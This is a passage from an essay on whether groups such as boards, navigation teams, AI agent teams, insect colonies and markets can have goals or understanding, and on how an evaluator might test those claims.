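Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism and present the simulation as a proof of concept. They assumed the form of the countries' utility functions instead of discovering it, and assumed that the interventions would affect only some of the parameters. A prediction that ignores the interventions is easy to beat, but Dennett's condition requires a comparison with the best model that doesn't use national goals, such as a neural network of the same size that predicts pollution directly from the changes in citizens' preferences. If that network predicted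 equally well, the simulation would show that national goals are an accurate way to describe these countries, but not that using them improves predictions.

### When a group concludes what its members reject

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit make a different case for group agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Their argument starts from a voting problem they call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors agree that their company should release a program if it works, is secure and has enough customers, but not otherwise.

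| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Are there enough customers? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's opinions are consistent, but the board's majority opinions are not, because the board accepts all three reasons for releasing the program and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board could restore consistency by voting only on the reasons and drawing the conclusion from the result, but it would then release a program that all three directors think it should withhold.

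A better voting method does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet all of these requirements when questions are connected in this way. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the members' opinions on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. To keep its opinions consistent, a group must therefore give up at least one of the other requirements, and one way is to let its answer to a question sometimes differ from what its members think about that question. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right, since such a group needs a point of view that can't be worked out from what most members think on each issue.

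The obvious reply is that the members and their rules explain everything. Anyone who knows the directors' nine answers about the reasons, and the rule for combining them, can work out that the board will release the program. Rupert's argument about Microsoft's intentions applies to the board's judgements too. List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes as a whole, together with the group's organisation, determine the group's attitudes. They deny only that the members' opinions on each question determine the group's opinion on that question.

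A spreadsheet could apply the board's rule and produce a consistent conclusion that all the directors reject, but nobody would say it had a goal. The dilemma therefore shows that a group's decisions can differ systematically from its members' opinions, but not that the group will pursue what it has decided.

A group-level description can still be useful even when the group's decisions can be derived from its members. Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict every physical movement on Earth without knowing that people have beliefs and desires. An Earthling hears a woman on the telephone agree that her husband will bring his boss home to dinner, and correctly predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it. In the passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that this success would seem "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone without the intentional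 strategy. The Martian could derive every movement but would miss the pattern that makes the prediction easy, and would not see that the two men would still have arrived if the usual road had been closed.

As Rupert noted, explaining a group by its members already uses psychology, which gives the rival observer here a big advantage over the Martian. To compare the two descriptions fairly, a judge could replace the directors one at a time and ask two people to predict the board's next decisions. One would know only the board's past decisions and stated aims, and the other would know the current directors' opinions and the voting rule. If the person who knew only the board's record did about as well after all three directors had changed, the board itself would show a stable pattern. To test whether that pattern included a goal, the judge could wait until a regulator blocked a release and see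 whether the board tried to remove the obstacle or only recorded another vote.

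## Deciding whether a group understands anything

A group can pursue a goal without understanding why its methods work. Suppose three AI agents look after a company's website. They notice that nobody can log in late in the week unless someone restarts the server, so they restart it every Wednesday evening, and they find another way to do it when the usual command fails. This is decent evidence that they have a goal. But if the owner asks whether a different server would need the same treatment, they may not know.

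A judge could mistake two lesser achievements for understanding. The agents may hold all the facts that explain the problem without anyone connecting them. They may also correctly predict when the problem will next happen without being able to explain why.

### What understanding requires

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) sets three minimum conditions for understanding why something is so. The subject must represent the fact and the reasons for it, represent them accurately, and grasp how the reasons support the fact. Grasping is the hardest of these to define. Boyd draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who describes it as a set of abilities, such as following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case.

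Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, holds that understanding something consists of having enough of the abilities appropriate to it. A student who has only memorised last year's exam answers lacks abilities such as recovering from a setback, applying the idea to a practical case and saying what would have happened if things had been different. The last ability is the most useful for judging a group, because new "what if" questions are easy to invent and hard to prepare for. On this view, a group understands something to the extent that it can use its grasp of how things depend on one another to answer such questions.

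Some philosophers object that understanding is a mental state and that abilities are only symptoms of it. Delarivière replies that nobody can inspect these states directly, and that if we met an extremely competent person with unexpected mental states, we would widen our idea of which states count as understanding rather than deny that the person understood.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a different difficulty by imagining a computer that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could take place within a time limit, and answers by looking up the reply. Nobody could build it, since even ten turns with 100 possible remarks at each would require storing 10²⁰ conversations. But the example shows that right answers are only evidence of understanding, and are better evidence when the questions are more varied.

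### Three facts in three places

Suppose that each of the three agents knows something different about the website.

| Agent | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Login agent | The website rejects every login once the server's clock is more than 5 minutes fast |
| Hardware agent | The clock gains 2 minutes a day |
| Maintenance agent | A restart corrects the clock, and the only scheduled restart is on Mondays at 9 a.m. |

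The clock gains two minutes a day, so it takes 2.5 days to gain five minutes. Without an extra restart, logins will fail from Wednesday at 9 p.m. until Monday morning. No single agent knows enough to work this out.

If the agents never communicate, the group holds this information only in the way a library does. Suppose a short script collects the 5 and the 2, divides one by the other, adds the result to the time of the last restart, and gets the right answer. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a similar research team. A physicist and a mathematician, who never discuss their tasks, each establish half of an argument for parallel universes, and an assistant who can't follow either half puts their results into a pre-written draft. According to this account, the team knows that parallel universes exist, though none of its members does. Even if that is right, the team doesn't seem to understand why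 they exist, because nobody in it could say what would follow if the physicist's half were slightly different.

A "what if" question also shows the script's limits. If someone restarted the server every two days, the clock would never be more than four minutes fast, so logins would never fail. The script would still predict a failure two and a half days after the last restart, because it doesn't account for the next one.

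The agents could do better by passing messages. The login agent sends its limit to the hardware agent, which converts it into 2.5 days. The maintenance agent compares this with the time until the next restart and reports a time of failure or no failure. This chain still works when the limit, the clock or the schedule changes, although no agent has all three facts. In the functional sense, the chain has a little understanding that no member has, but only a little, because it has no way to handle a question about, say, adding a second server.

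If the agents instead post everything in a shared chat and one of them writes out the explanation, that agent now understands the problem by itself. The group produced the understanding, but there is no need to say the group has it.

### A room that answers in Chinese

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that a system can answer questions perfectly and understand nothing. Searle was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. Given a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story never said so.

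Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for answering some symbols with others, going only by their shapes. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers to questions about Chinese stories match those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

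Defenders of the program answered with what Searle calls the systems reply. They said the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. People who say a group understands something that none of its members understand reason the same way.

Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so the system couldn't understand it either. Some suggest that he would contain two systems, one for each language. Searle answers that these would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

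The man's failure to understand Chinese may not show that the system fails to understand it. Someone who had memorised a chess program and worked through it line by line could beat a champion without being able to say why any of his moves was good. Questioning him about chess would reveal little about what the program could do. The Chinese system does understand the stories by the test of "what if" questions, since it can say in Chinese what would probably have happened if the hamburger had been good.

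Searle thinks no test of this kind is adequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he holds that computers manipulate strings of symbols by rules of syntax and do not understand meaning. The two sides therefore agree about everything an observer would see, so no experiment on a group could decide between them.

If Searle is right, no AI agent understands anything, and connecting a dozen of them only adds more symbol manipulation. His argument is weaker against a group of people, who do know what hamburgers are, though it still warns against inferring understanding from good answers. If the systems reply is right, every member of a group could truthfully deny understanding an answer that the group as a whole understands. Either way, someone who knew Chinese presumably wrote the room's rules, so anyone judging such a room should find out how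 much of the work that person had already done.

### A nation that acts out a mind

Two years before Searle's paper, Block had described a much larger system, in which officials in China agree to imitate a human mind for an hour. Each of the country's billion people acts as one neuron, exchanging signals with others by radio, and together they reproduce the pattern of activity in a brain. Functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, implies that the nation would then have that mind. Block thought this was absurd. As the lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia* explain, he accused functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them.

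Delarivière adapts the case to understanding. Every person on a planet plays the part of a neuron, so that the planet matches an expert's brain and body in every detail, and it takes a written exam using enormous hands. Every reason to say that the human expert understands the subject also applies to the planet, so anyone who disagrees should say which difference matters and why.

This is a good reply about understanding in the functional sense. Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States addresses the further question of whether the planet would feel anything.

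If the nation or planet does understand something, its members' knowledge of the subject is irrelevant, because they only need to know when to send a signal. This makes the case a clear example of understanding that belongs to the whole, but also very unlike real groups, in which people contribute what they know and one of them may know all of it. Block's nation is therefore relevant to whether group understanding is possible, but it is not evidence that any existing group has it.

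### Bringing a ship into harbour

Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) is the most detailed study of a real group. It describes how a navigation team of up to ten people on an American naval ship works out the ship's position near land, usually every three minutes.

| Person | What they know during a fix | What they can't observe from their post |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker on each side of the ship | The direction of a landmark visible from that side | Landmarks on the other side; where the lines cross on the chart |
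| Recorder | The time and all the reported bearings | The landmarks |
| Plotter | Where the lines drawn from the landmarks cross, and so where the ship is | The landmarks |

One ship, which Hutchins calls the *Palau*, lost steam power while entering harbour, and its gyrocompass failed. Until then, the bearing takers had read each landmark's direction from true north straight off their instruments. Now they could measure only its angle from the ship's bow, and the team had to calculate

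true bearing = angle from the bow + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own metal, and variation is the difference between magnetic and true north. In an invented example, a bearing taker measures a lighthouse at 40° from the bow, the ship's magnetic compass shows a heading of 330°, a table of corrections lists a deviation of 2°, and the chart lists a variation of 14°. These add up to 386°, so the lighthouse's true bearing is 26° after subtracting a full circle.

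Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions. The last three terms are the same for every landmark sighted at the same moment, so a team that adds them once and reuses the result needs only five. The plotter and recorder divided the arithmetic in several ways before they settled on this method. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that the method came from each man adjusting to what the other was giving him, rather than from the conscious design that people usually assume is behind a new way of working. He argues that the team was using the method before either man could have described it.

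The ship anchored safely. Boyd quotes Hutchins's conclusion that "no single individual on the bridge acting alone" could have managed this. That is strong evidence that the group could do something no member could do alone, but weaker evidence that it understood something they did not, because one person can't stand on both sides of a ship and draw on a chart at once, however much they understand.

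The sailors' knowledge also overlapped. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of the case, explains that sailors move through increasingly difficult jobs and can supervise the people doing their old ones. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* reports that this overlap helps the team keep working when one part fails. Because of the overlap, a senior navigator could probably also explain the whole procedure. The new division of labour is more likely to have belonged to the group alone, but a good procedure that nobody can yet explain is closer to skill than to understanding.

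#### From navigation to group minds

*Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010) generalises from studies of problem-solving and memory in groups. It argues that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how their members are organised and go beyond the sum of what each can do. The crew of the *Palau* fits this description. Its total weight is only a sum, so it stays the same when two sailors swap places, but its fix of the ship's position depends on organisation and would be wrong if two bearings were swapped in the log. Theiner and colleagues use the term "demergentists" for people who rule out cognition above the level of the individual in advance, and say they should explain why cognition would stop there.

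That demand is fair, but it doesn't follow that the group is a thinker in addition to its members. Ludwig replies that solving a problem together requires only several agents, and everything Hutchins observed is compatible with that view.

In *Distributing cognition* (2008), Bryce Huebner rejects the common view that mental states of groups are at best superfluous and at worst wildly implausible. In *Macrocognition* he argues that a human mind is a collection of specialised systems, each of which handles part of a task and passes on its results. If that is how people come to have minds, a similarly organised group could have one too.

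Huebner's restrictions exclude most groups. He advises against positing a collective mind where the group's capacities are of the same kind as its members', where a few powerful people have set up the group to serve their own aims, or where the group's behaviour comes from simple rules that its members follow. The first restriction is a difficulty for the *Palau*, since a plotter who can fix a ship's position on a quiet day has the same kind of capacity as the team.

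### If the members' states explain everything

Rupert argues against attributing intentions to Microsoft because its members' states already explain everything. He applies the same argument to animal foraging, which looks more like collective problem-solving. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, many groups of animals distribute themselves in about the same proportions, which uses the food efficiently. But an individual great tit already divides its own visits this way, so the efficient distribution of a hundred great tits is just the sum of their individual behavior.

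The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested to Rupert that groups might show distinctive patterns of their own. Rupert answers that if a pattern is a straightforward combination of other patterns of the same kind, it leaves nothing further to explain. His answer works well for the great tits, but it is less clear that it works for the navigators, whose result depended on who told what to whom.

Huebner objects that the argument would eliminate people's mental states too, because systems inside a person's head already carry the same information as the person's beliefs. Rupert largely accepts this, and says that a person has no mental states beyond the activity of those systems. But if a person can understand something with no state beyond the organised activity of the parts, a group might not need one either.

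Delarivière thinks the case for group understanding depends on how hard it is to translate statements about the group into statements about its members. A novel assembled from every other sentence of existing books owes its character mostly to whoever selected the sentences, even though other people wrote them. Similarly, the more a group's answers depend on a complicated process of selecting and transforming its members' contributions, the less we learn by describing the members one at a time. By this standard, Hutchins slightly weakens his own case by explaining the *Palau* so clearly in terms of who knew what.

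Rupert counts a state as cognitive if it belongs to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour, and considers it an open question whether any group has such a set. Three agents connected for an afternoon are a poor candidate. A navigation team whose roles continue as sailors come and go is a better one, though its individual members may still account for everything it does.

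### More than having an expert

A group can pass an exam because one member knows the subject. Delarivière describes a class of experts and novices who take turns adding their own answers to a single exam paper. Some answers will be excellent, but the paper as a whole won't resemble the work of someone who understands the subject. If the class entered only the answers most members agreed on, its answers would be more consistent, but saying that "the class" understands would still be shorthand for saying that most of its members do.

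Understanding in every member may not be enough either. Boyd imagines two historians who each partly understand why Rome fell. One believes the main cause was invasion and the other believes it was corruption. Each cause would have been sufficient by itself, so both of them are partly right. Yet the pair can't offer a consistent explanation or agree on what lessons to draw, so Boyd concludes that as a group they don't understand it. (The discursive dilemma causes similar trouble.)

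Boyd's own condition is that members rely on one another. Each must recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal and couldn't reach it alone. This excludes a student project in which one person does all the work. In a large laboratory, people may rely only on their immediate colleagues, as long as the teams rely on one another.

The main example compares two garages with equally skilled specialists. In one, the mechanics trust each other and pass cars along in order. In the other, they work haphazardly and keep rechecking each other's work. Both garages usually fix the car. But if a noise comes from the brakes and the wheel alignment together, only the first garage can explain it, and Boyd concludes that it understands the problem as a group. However, the garages differ in communication as well as in trust, and communication seems to explain most of the first garage's advantage.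 Mechanics who distrusted one another but shared their findings might identify the cause sooner.

One could object that the group only produces understanding, which a particular person then has. Boyd replies that no mechanic understands the whole car, so if the understanding belongs to anything, it must belong to the garage. But each mechanic may understand one part of the car without any mechanic, or the garage itself, understanding how the parts combine. And if the brake specialist hears about the alignment and explains the noise to the customer, that specialist now understands the noise.

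*Do Scientific Communities Understand* treats a scientific community's understanding as a fiction that still captures real features of scientists' social life. An evaluator can accept this view and still test for the abilities the fiction describes.

### What to look for

Three kinds of observation would support a claim that a group understands something in the functional sense. The table applies them to the website.

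| Observation | What the three agents might do | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to new questions that no member could answer | Say that logins would never fail with a restart every two days | One agent gathered all the facts |
| Detection and repair of the group's own errors | Trace a wrong prediction to a wrong figure for the clock | A person or a built-in rule checks every figure |
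| Expected failures after someone cuts a link | Lose the ability to predict failures, but still say how fast the clock may run | The cut damaged something besides that link |

The questions should be new, and each should depend on facts that different members hold. There should also be enough of them to make a perfect score by guessing unlikely. A group that guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

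The judge should put the same questions to every member separately, both before and after the group answers. If nobody could answer beforehand but one member can explain everything afterwards, the discussion taught that member, and the claim of understanding should be about that member. If the group can explain its answer only when several members each supply a part, the case that the group understands is much stronger. It also helps to give one agent, at the start, all the information the members held separately. If this agent does as well as the group, the group succeeded by combining scattered information, not by reasoning better than a member could.

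To test for repair, an experimenter could tell the hardware agent that the clock gains 0.2 minutes a day. The group would expect the clock to take 25 days to gain five minutes, so it would predict no failures with weekly restarts. But logins would fail on Wednesday night. If the agents only restarted the server, they would restore service without finding their mistake. They would show some grasp of the cause if they worked out that five minutes in two and a half days means two minutes a day, corrected the figure, and then correctly predicted what would happen under a new schedule.

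Before cutting a link, the judge should write down which answers the group ought to lose. Without messages from the hardware agent, the other agents should still be able to report that a clock seven minutes fast would block logins and that a restart would correct it, but they should not be able to predict when the clock will be that fast. If they still can, the missing fact was available somewhere else. If they can no longer answer anything, the cut shows only that the group needs the hardware agent, which would also be true if that agent had been doing all the work. The judge should also cut a link that carries just as many messages about something unrelated, to check that the loss comes from the missing information rather than the disruption.

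## Judging ant and bee colonies

Insect colonies provide the best controlled evidence in this debate. The members' own intelligence explains less of what the group does in a colony than in a group of people or AI agents, though it isn't negligible. Longhorn crazy ants, which carry food home in teams, have between 250,000 and a million neurons each, according to ScienceBlog. Experimenters can also give the same task to a colony and a single ant, and repeat it with new colonies.

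### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the old queen and cluster nearby, while several hundred of the oldest search for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable hollow inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance that indicates the site's direction and distance. She dances longer for a better site, so better sites attract more visitors, who inspect them and may dance too. Each scout dances less after every trip, so support for a poor site fades.

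Scouts also give rival dancers a "stop signal", a brief vibration delivered by butting them with the head. One signal has little visible effect, but a dancer who receives several soon stops dancing. The contest ends when enough scouts, perhaps 20 to 30, are at one site at the same time. No bee needs to have seen more than one site for the scouts to reach this quorum. They then return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the others to warm up for flight.

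Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, investigated which scouts send stop signals to which dancers. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and offered each two identical boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, then counted the stop signals that dancers received.

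| Stage | Signals from scouts of the other box | Signals from scouts of the same box |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a box | 213 | 24 |
| Preparing to leave | 185 | 210 |

While a swarm was choosing between two boxes, dancers for each box received stop signals mostly from scouts for the other box, a pattern called cross-inhibition. Once the swarm had chosen, scouts stopped dancers for both boxes in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. In two more swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received a stop signal before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. If scouts had been signalling indiscriminately, the two figures should have been about the same.

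Seeley and colleagues inferred the effect of the signals from their timing and did not block them to test this. In 109 other dances, the signals came mostly near the end, even when the dance was long, which suggests that the signals caused the bees to stop dancing.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows what cross-inhibition adds. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and *U* the share committed to neither. Then

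change in *A* = *gU* + *rAU* − *aA* − *sAB*

The four terms represent scouts who discover site A for themselves, scouts whom dancers recruit, scouts who lose interest, and scouts whom B's supporters silence. If the sites are equally good, the same equation holds for *B* with the letters swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in (*A* − *B*) = (*rU* − *a*)(*A* − *B*)

Suppose the two sides are tied and steady, each with a share *x*. The first equation then implies that *rU* − *a* equals *sx* − *gU*/*x*. A small lead therefore grows only if *sx*² is greater than *gU*, that is, if stop signals remove supporters faster than independent discoveries add them. Otherwise the sides drift back to a tie, and the swarm may never leave. If scouts silenced dancers for both sites equally, the tie would persist however many signals they sent. The full model gives the same results and also predicts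 that a swarm will settle on the better site if the sites differ enough in quality.

Real swarms usually find the better site. In an earlier experiment by Seeley and Susannah Buhrman, four out of five swarms chose the one excellent box among five. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. Seeley told The Cornell Daily Sun (2012) that a swarm tends to settle on the best site even if it finds a poorer one first.

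### The likeness to a brain

James Marshall and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that insect colonies make choices in much the same way as a standard model of decision-making in the primate brain, which describes, for instance, how a monkey judges which way dots on a screen are moving. In the model, two populations of neurons accumulate noisy evidence, and each suppresses the other in proportion to its own activity. The first to reach a threshold determines the choice. With the right settings, this is the fastest possible procedure for any given error rate. They showed that a colony could in principle match it if scouts for one nest site directly converted scouts for the other.

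Seeley and colleagues, who included Marshall, looked for cross-inhibition in bees because it was important in the brain models. They found it, but not in the form of direct conversion, which by their analysis would leave a swarm deadlocked between equal sites. This is a much better use of an analogy than looking for brain waves in Internet traffic, because it pointed to a specific signal between specific bees, and the observations could have shown no such pattern.

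The likeness is good evidence that a swarm and part of a brain solve one kind of problem by similar means, but not that the swarm shares the brain's other abilities, any more than a circuit that compares two directions of movement can by itself recognise a face. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* (2025) describes the connections between animals in a group as temporary, anonymous and noisy, whereas those between neurons are stable and specific. It adds that individual ants, fish and birds have considerable abilities, which models of swarms tend to ignore.

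### Colonies compared with lone ants

These bee experiments had no baseline of a scout choosing alone. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which live in hollow acorns and rock crevices, allow this comparison because an isolated worker will also choose a nest. In a colony, a scout that accepts a site leads nestmates there one at a time. Once the site holds a quorum, scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there, which is much faster than leading them.

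In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) tested whether ants choose worse when they have too many options. They gave colonies and lone ants a choice of either two or eight nests, half of which were good. Having eight options harmed the colonies' decisions less than the lone ants' decisions. Each ant in a colony visited only a few of the nests, while a lone ant had to visit many.

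Sasaki and Pratt (2010), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared how lone ants and colonies respond to an irrelevant alternative when choosing a nest. These ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. One nest was darker and the other had a narrower entrance, so neither was better in every way. The experimenters then added a decoy that was similar to one of the two but clearly worse. The decoy should have made no difference, but it changed lone ants' preferences between the original two nests, while colonies' preferences stayed the same.

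A third experiment varied the difficulty of the choice. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues (2013) found that colonies chose better than lone ants when two nests were almost equally good, but worse when one nest was obviously better.

Comparing a colony with a lone ant shows only whether the colony does better than its average member. A more demanding baseline is a vote among many ants that have each chosen alone.

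| Test | Which did better? | Would a vote among lone ants do as well as the colony? |
|---|---|---|
| Many nests | Colony | Perhaps, if lone ants still choose better than chance |
| Irrelevant decoy | Colony | No, because the decoy biases the voters in the same direction |
| Two similar nests | Colony | Perhaps, if each ant is right more than half the time |
| Two very different nests | Lone ant | It would do better than the colony |

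The second and fourth rows are the most informative. The colony's resistance to the decoy must come from how it organises the search, not from pooling. The last result also counts against simple pooling, because a vote among ants that are usually right would choose better than a lone ant. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the colony's mistakes to positive feedback. Recruitment amplifies small differences, which helps when the nests are similar but can also commit the colony to a poor nest that a few ants accepted early.

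An ant colony can choose the better nest without any ant comparing nests. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models each ant as either accepting a site that meets its standard or continuing to search. Suppose the ants' standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A nest of quality 8 will satisfy 80% of its visitors and a nest of quality 6 will satisfy 60%, so the better nest gains support faster. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) found similarly varied standards among workers of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies preferred the better of two options. A colony therefore does not need a hidden expert to choose well, but part of its success may be a simple vote among its members.

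Comparing colonies with lone ants may be unfair to the lone ants. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes that workers rarely decide anything alone and did not evolve to, so some of their errors could come from isolation. Colonies are not always rational either, since *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes *Temnothorax* colonies as unaffected by irrelevant alternatives only in some situations.

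### Ants and people carrying the same load

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle. They could do this because ants and people are almost the only animals that cooperate to carry large loads. The task was to move a T-shaped object through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The object fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move is wrong. The experimenters scaled the maze and the load to the size of the group. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which mistook the load for food.

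Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* reports these success rates from the paper. The rates use different measures for ants and people, so they show how group size affected each species but not how the two compare.

| Solver | Ants that solved the puzzle eventually | People who solved it in under 13 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Very few | About 60% |
| Small group of ants (about 7) | About half | |
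| Large group of ants (about 80) | All | |
| People in groups, no talking or gestures | | About 17% |
| People in groups, free to talk | | About 75% |

In the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, people did better than ants on average, though the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. Human groups that could talk performed about as well as the average person and did not match their best member.

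An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls it towards the nest. After about ten seconds, she pulls in whichever direction the load is already moving. In a large group, one newcomer can barely change that direction, so the load keeps going, hits a wall and slides along it until it finds an opening. Small groups, however, wander and get stuck. The shared direction of pull thus works as a short-term memory for the group, although no ant has to remember anything. Simulated ants with these rules performed much like the real ones.

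Physics alone could explain some of an ant team's success at moving a load through a maze. In 2026, Ofer Feinerman and his colleagues compared ant teams in several mazes with a simulated load that moved under gravity and random shaking. Feinerman told Popular Science (2026) that if one tilted and shook a simple maze, "the load would eventually fall out." Success in a simple maze is thus almost no evidence of intelligence. In harder mazes, larger teams did better than smaller ones, and the simulation did worse than the ants until the researchers gave it ant-like features, such as a pull that moves between different points on the load. They still had to adjust the simulation for each maze, whereas the ants seemed to use the same rules in all of them.

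An intervention gives more direct evidence that the carriers form an organised whole. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), a robot gently pushed a load attached to a hinge, with about the force of two or three ants. Two to four ants moved the load erratically, and larger groups moved it steadily. Groups near the transition from erratic to steady motion responded most to the robot. If the ants were pulling independently, there would be no reason to expect the response to peak at a particular group size.

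### When the same rules trap the group

Army ants are nearly blind and find their way by following the scent that others leave. If rain or an obstacle cuts some of them off, the leaders may cross their own trail and begin to follow it. Every lap strengthens the scent, and the ants keep circling, in what is known as an ant mill, until many die of exhaustion. The naturalist William Beebe described one in Guyana in 1921 that was about 370 metres around. A lap took an ant about two and a half hours, and the mill lasted two days.

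Each ant in a mill is behaving normally, following the rule that usually brings the column to food and home. Trails cause a milder version of the same problem when the environment changes. If ants have a long and a short path from the start, scent usually builds up faster on the short one. But *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* explains that once a trail is well established, ants seem unable to switch to a shortcut, because the few that try it cannot compete with the scent on the old path.

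These failures show that the mechanism doesn't check whether the group is getting anywhere, whereas a person who kept passing the same tree would eventually notice. The failures aren't enough to show that colonies are unintelligent, since people also have illusions and bad habits.

### A verdict on each claim

The evidence that colonies outperform their members is strong for some tasks. Large teams of crazy ants solved a puzzle that very few lone ants could, so the teams probably pass the strict test of beating their best member, unless the few ants that succeeded alone could do so every time. For nest choice, the colony's advantage over a lone ant disappears when the choice is easy, and experimenters have more often compared colonies with typical ants than with the best ant or with a vote.

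The claim about structure has the best support of the four. Researchers have identified the signals that connect the members, built models that reproduce the group's behaviour from those signals, and used the robot to test how the group responds to an intervention. This evidence supports weak emergence, since the colony's behaviour follows from how the insects interact.

Colonies pursue narrow goals in the functional sense. A bee swarm settles on a good home from different starting points, and crazy ants use several means to get food to the nest. CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* reports that when a carrying team reaches a dead end, individual ants that know the way help to free it. Other ants clear the route. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, a load took a median of 12.8 seconds to pass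 through an empty corridor and 182.3 seconds to pass through one full of small beads, which ants had to remove first. Single ants could already get past the beads, so the clearing helped the load through but did not help the ants that did it.

The rival explanation is that each ant removes beads wherever it detects a certain scent. An experimenter could test this by laying the scent where no load will pass. If the ants cleared that area every time, the goal of getting the food home would better explain why the rule evolved than what the colony was doing during the test. Even then, that goal would remain a short and useful way to predict how the ants pulling food and the ants clearing beads act together in an unfamiliar place.

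There is little evidence that colonies understand the problems they solve. The best argument in favour is that crazy ants solve mazes of many shapes without any adjustment, and applying the same ability to new cases is part of understanding. But a rule such as sliding along walls also works in many mazes, and following it requires no grasp of why it works. Feinerman told Nautilus that, unlike the ants, each person who enters the puzzle understands it. Better evidence would be a team of ants that met the same dead end repeatedly, began to avoid it, and then tried it again after the experimenter had visibly widened the opening. Researchers would also need to find out whether any single ant had learned the route. NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that Feinerman and his colleagues are still investigating whether the ants' ability to handle so many puzzles lies in individual brains or in some unexplored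 property of the group.

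## Judging markets

Unlike ants, traders can reason about what they are doing, so a market's good results could come from clever traders, from the way the market connects them, or from both. Hayek gave the classic argument that the connections matter. He wrote that "the whole acts as one market" although nobody surveys all of it, because people's limited views overlap and news can pass through many intermediaries. If he was right, a price can reflect knowledge that no single trader has. Economists can test this in laboratories by controlling what each trader knows.

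### Prices that combine clues

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, had people trade a security, a claim whose payment depends on which of several events has happened. As an invented example, suppose it pays 10, 20 or 60 with equal probability, and the true amount is 60. The experimenter tells half the traders that it is not 10 and the other half that it is not 20. No trader knows the amount, but anyone with both clues could work it out.

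Going only by their own clues, the traders who have ruled out 10 should value the security at 40, and those who have ruled out 20 should value it at 35. The average of these estimates is 37.5, so a price near 60 would beat both the best individual estimate and the average. Such a price could arise if traders learn from one another's bids. A trader who has ruled out 20 knows that the amount is 10 or 60. If it were 10, the other half would have ruled out 60 and would value the security at only 15. So when someone bids 38, this trader can infer that the amount is 60.

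Plott and Sunder ran three series of markets, and in two of them prices came to reflect the traders' combined clues. In one of these, the security was worth the same to every trader. In the other, traders could buy a separate security for each event. Prices did not come to reflect the combined clues in the third series, where a single security paid different amounts to different traders. A high bid there could mean that the bidder had a good clue, or only that the security paid that bidder more.

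The successes have been hard to repeat. Deck, DeSantis and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, reran the key experiments and found weaker evidence. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues concluded that under the original conditions, prices very probably do not combine the clues. They did get prices to combine the clues by mixing features of the original markets in a new way, but they call the effect fragile and expect it only in limited circumstances.

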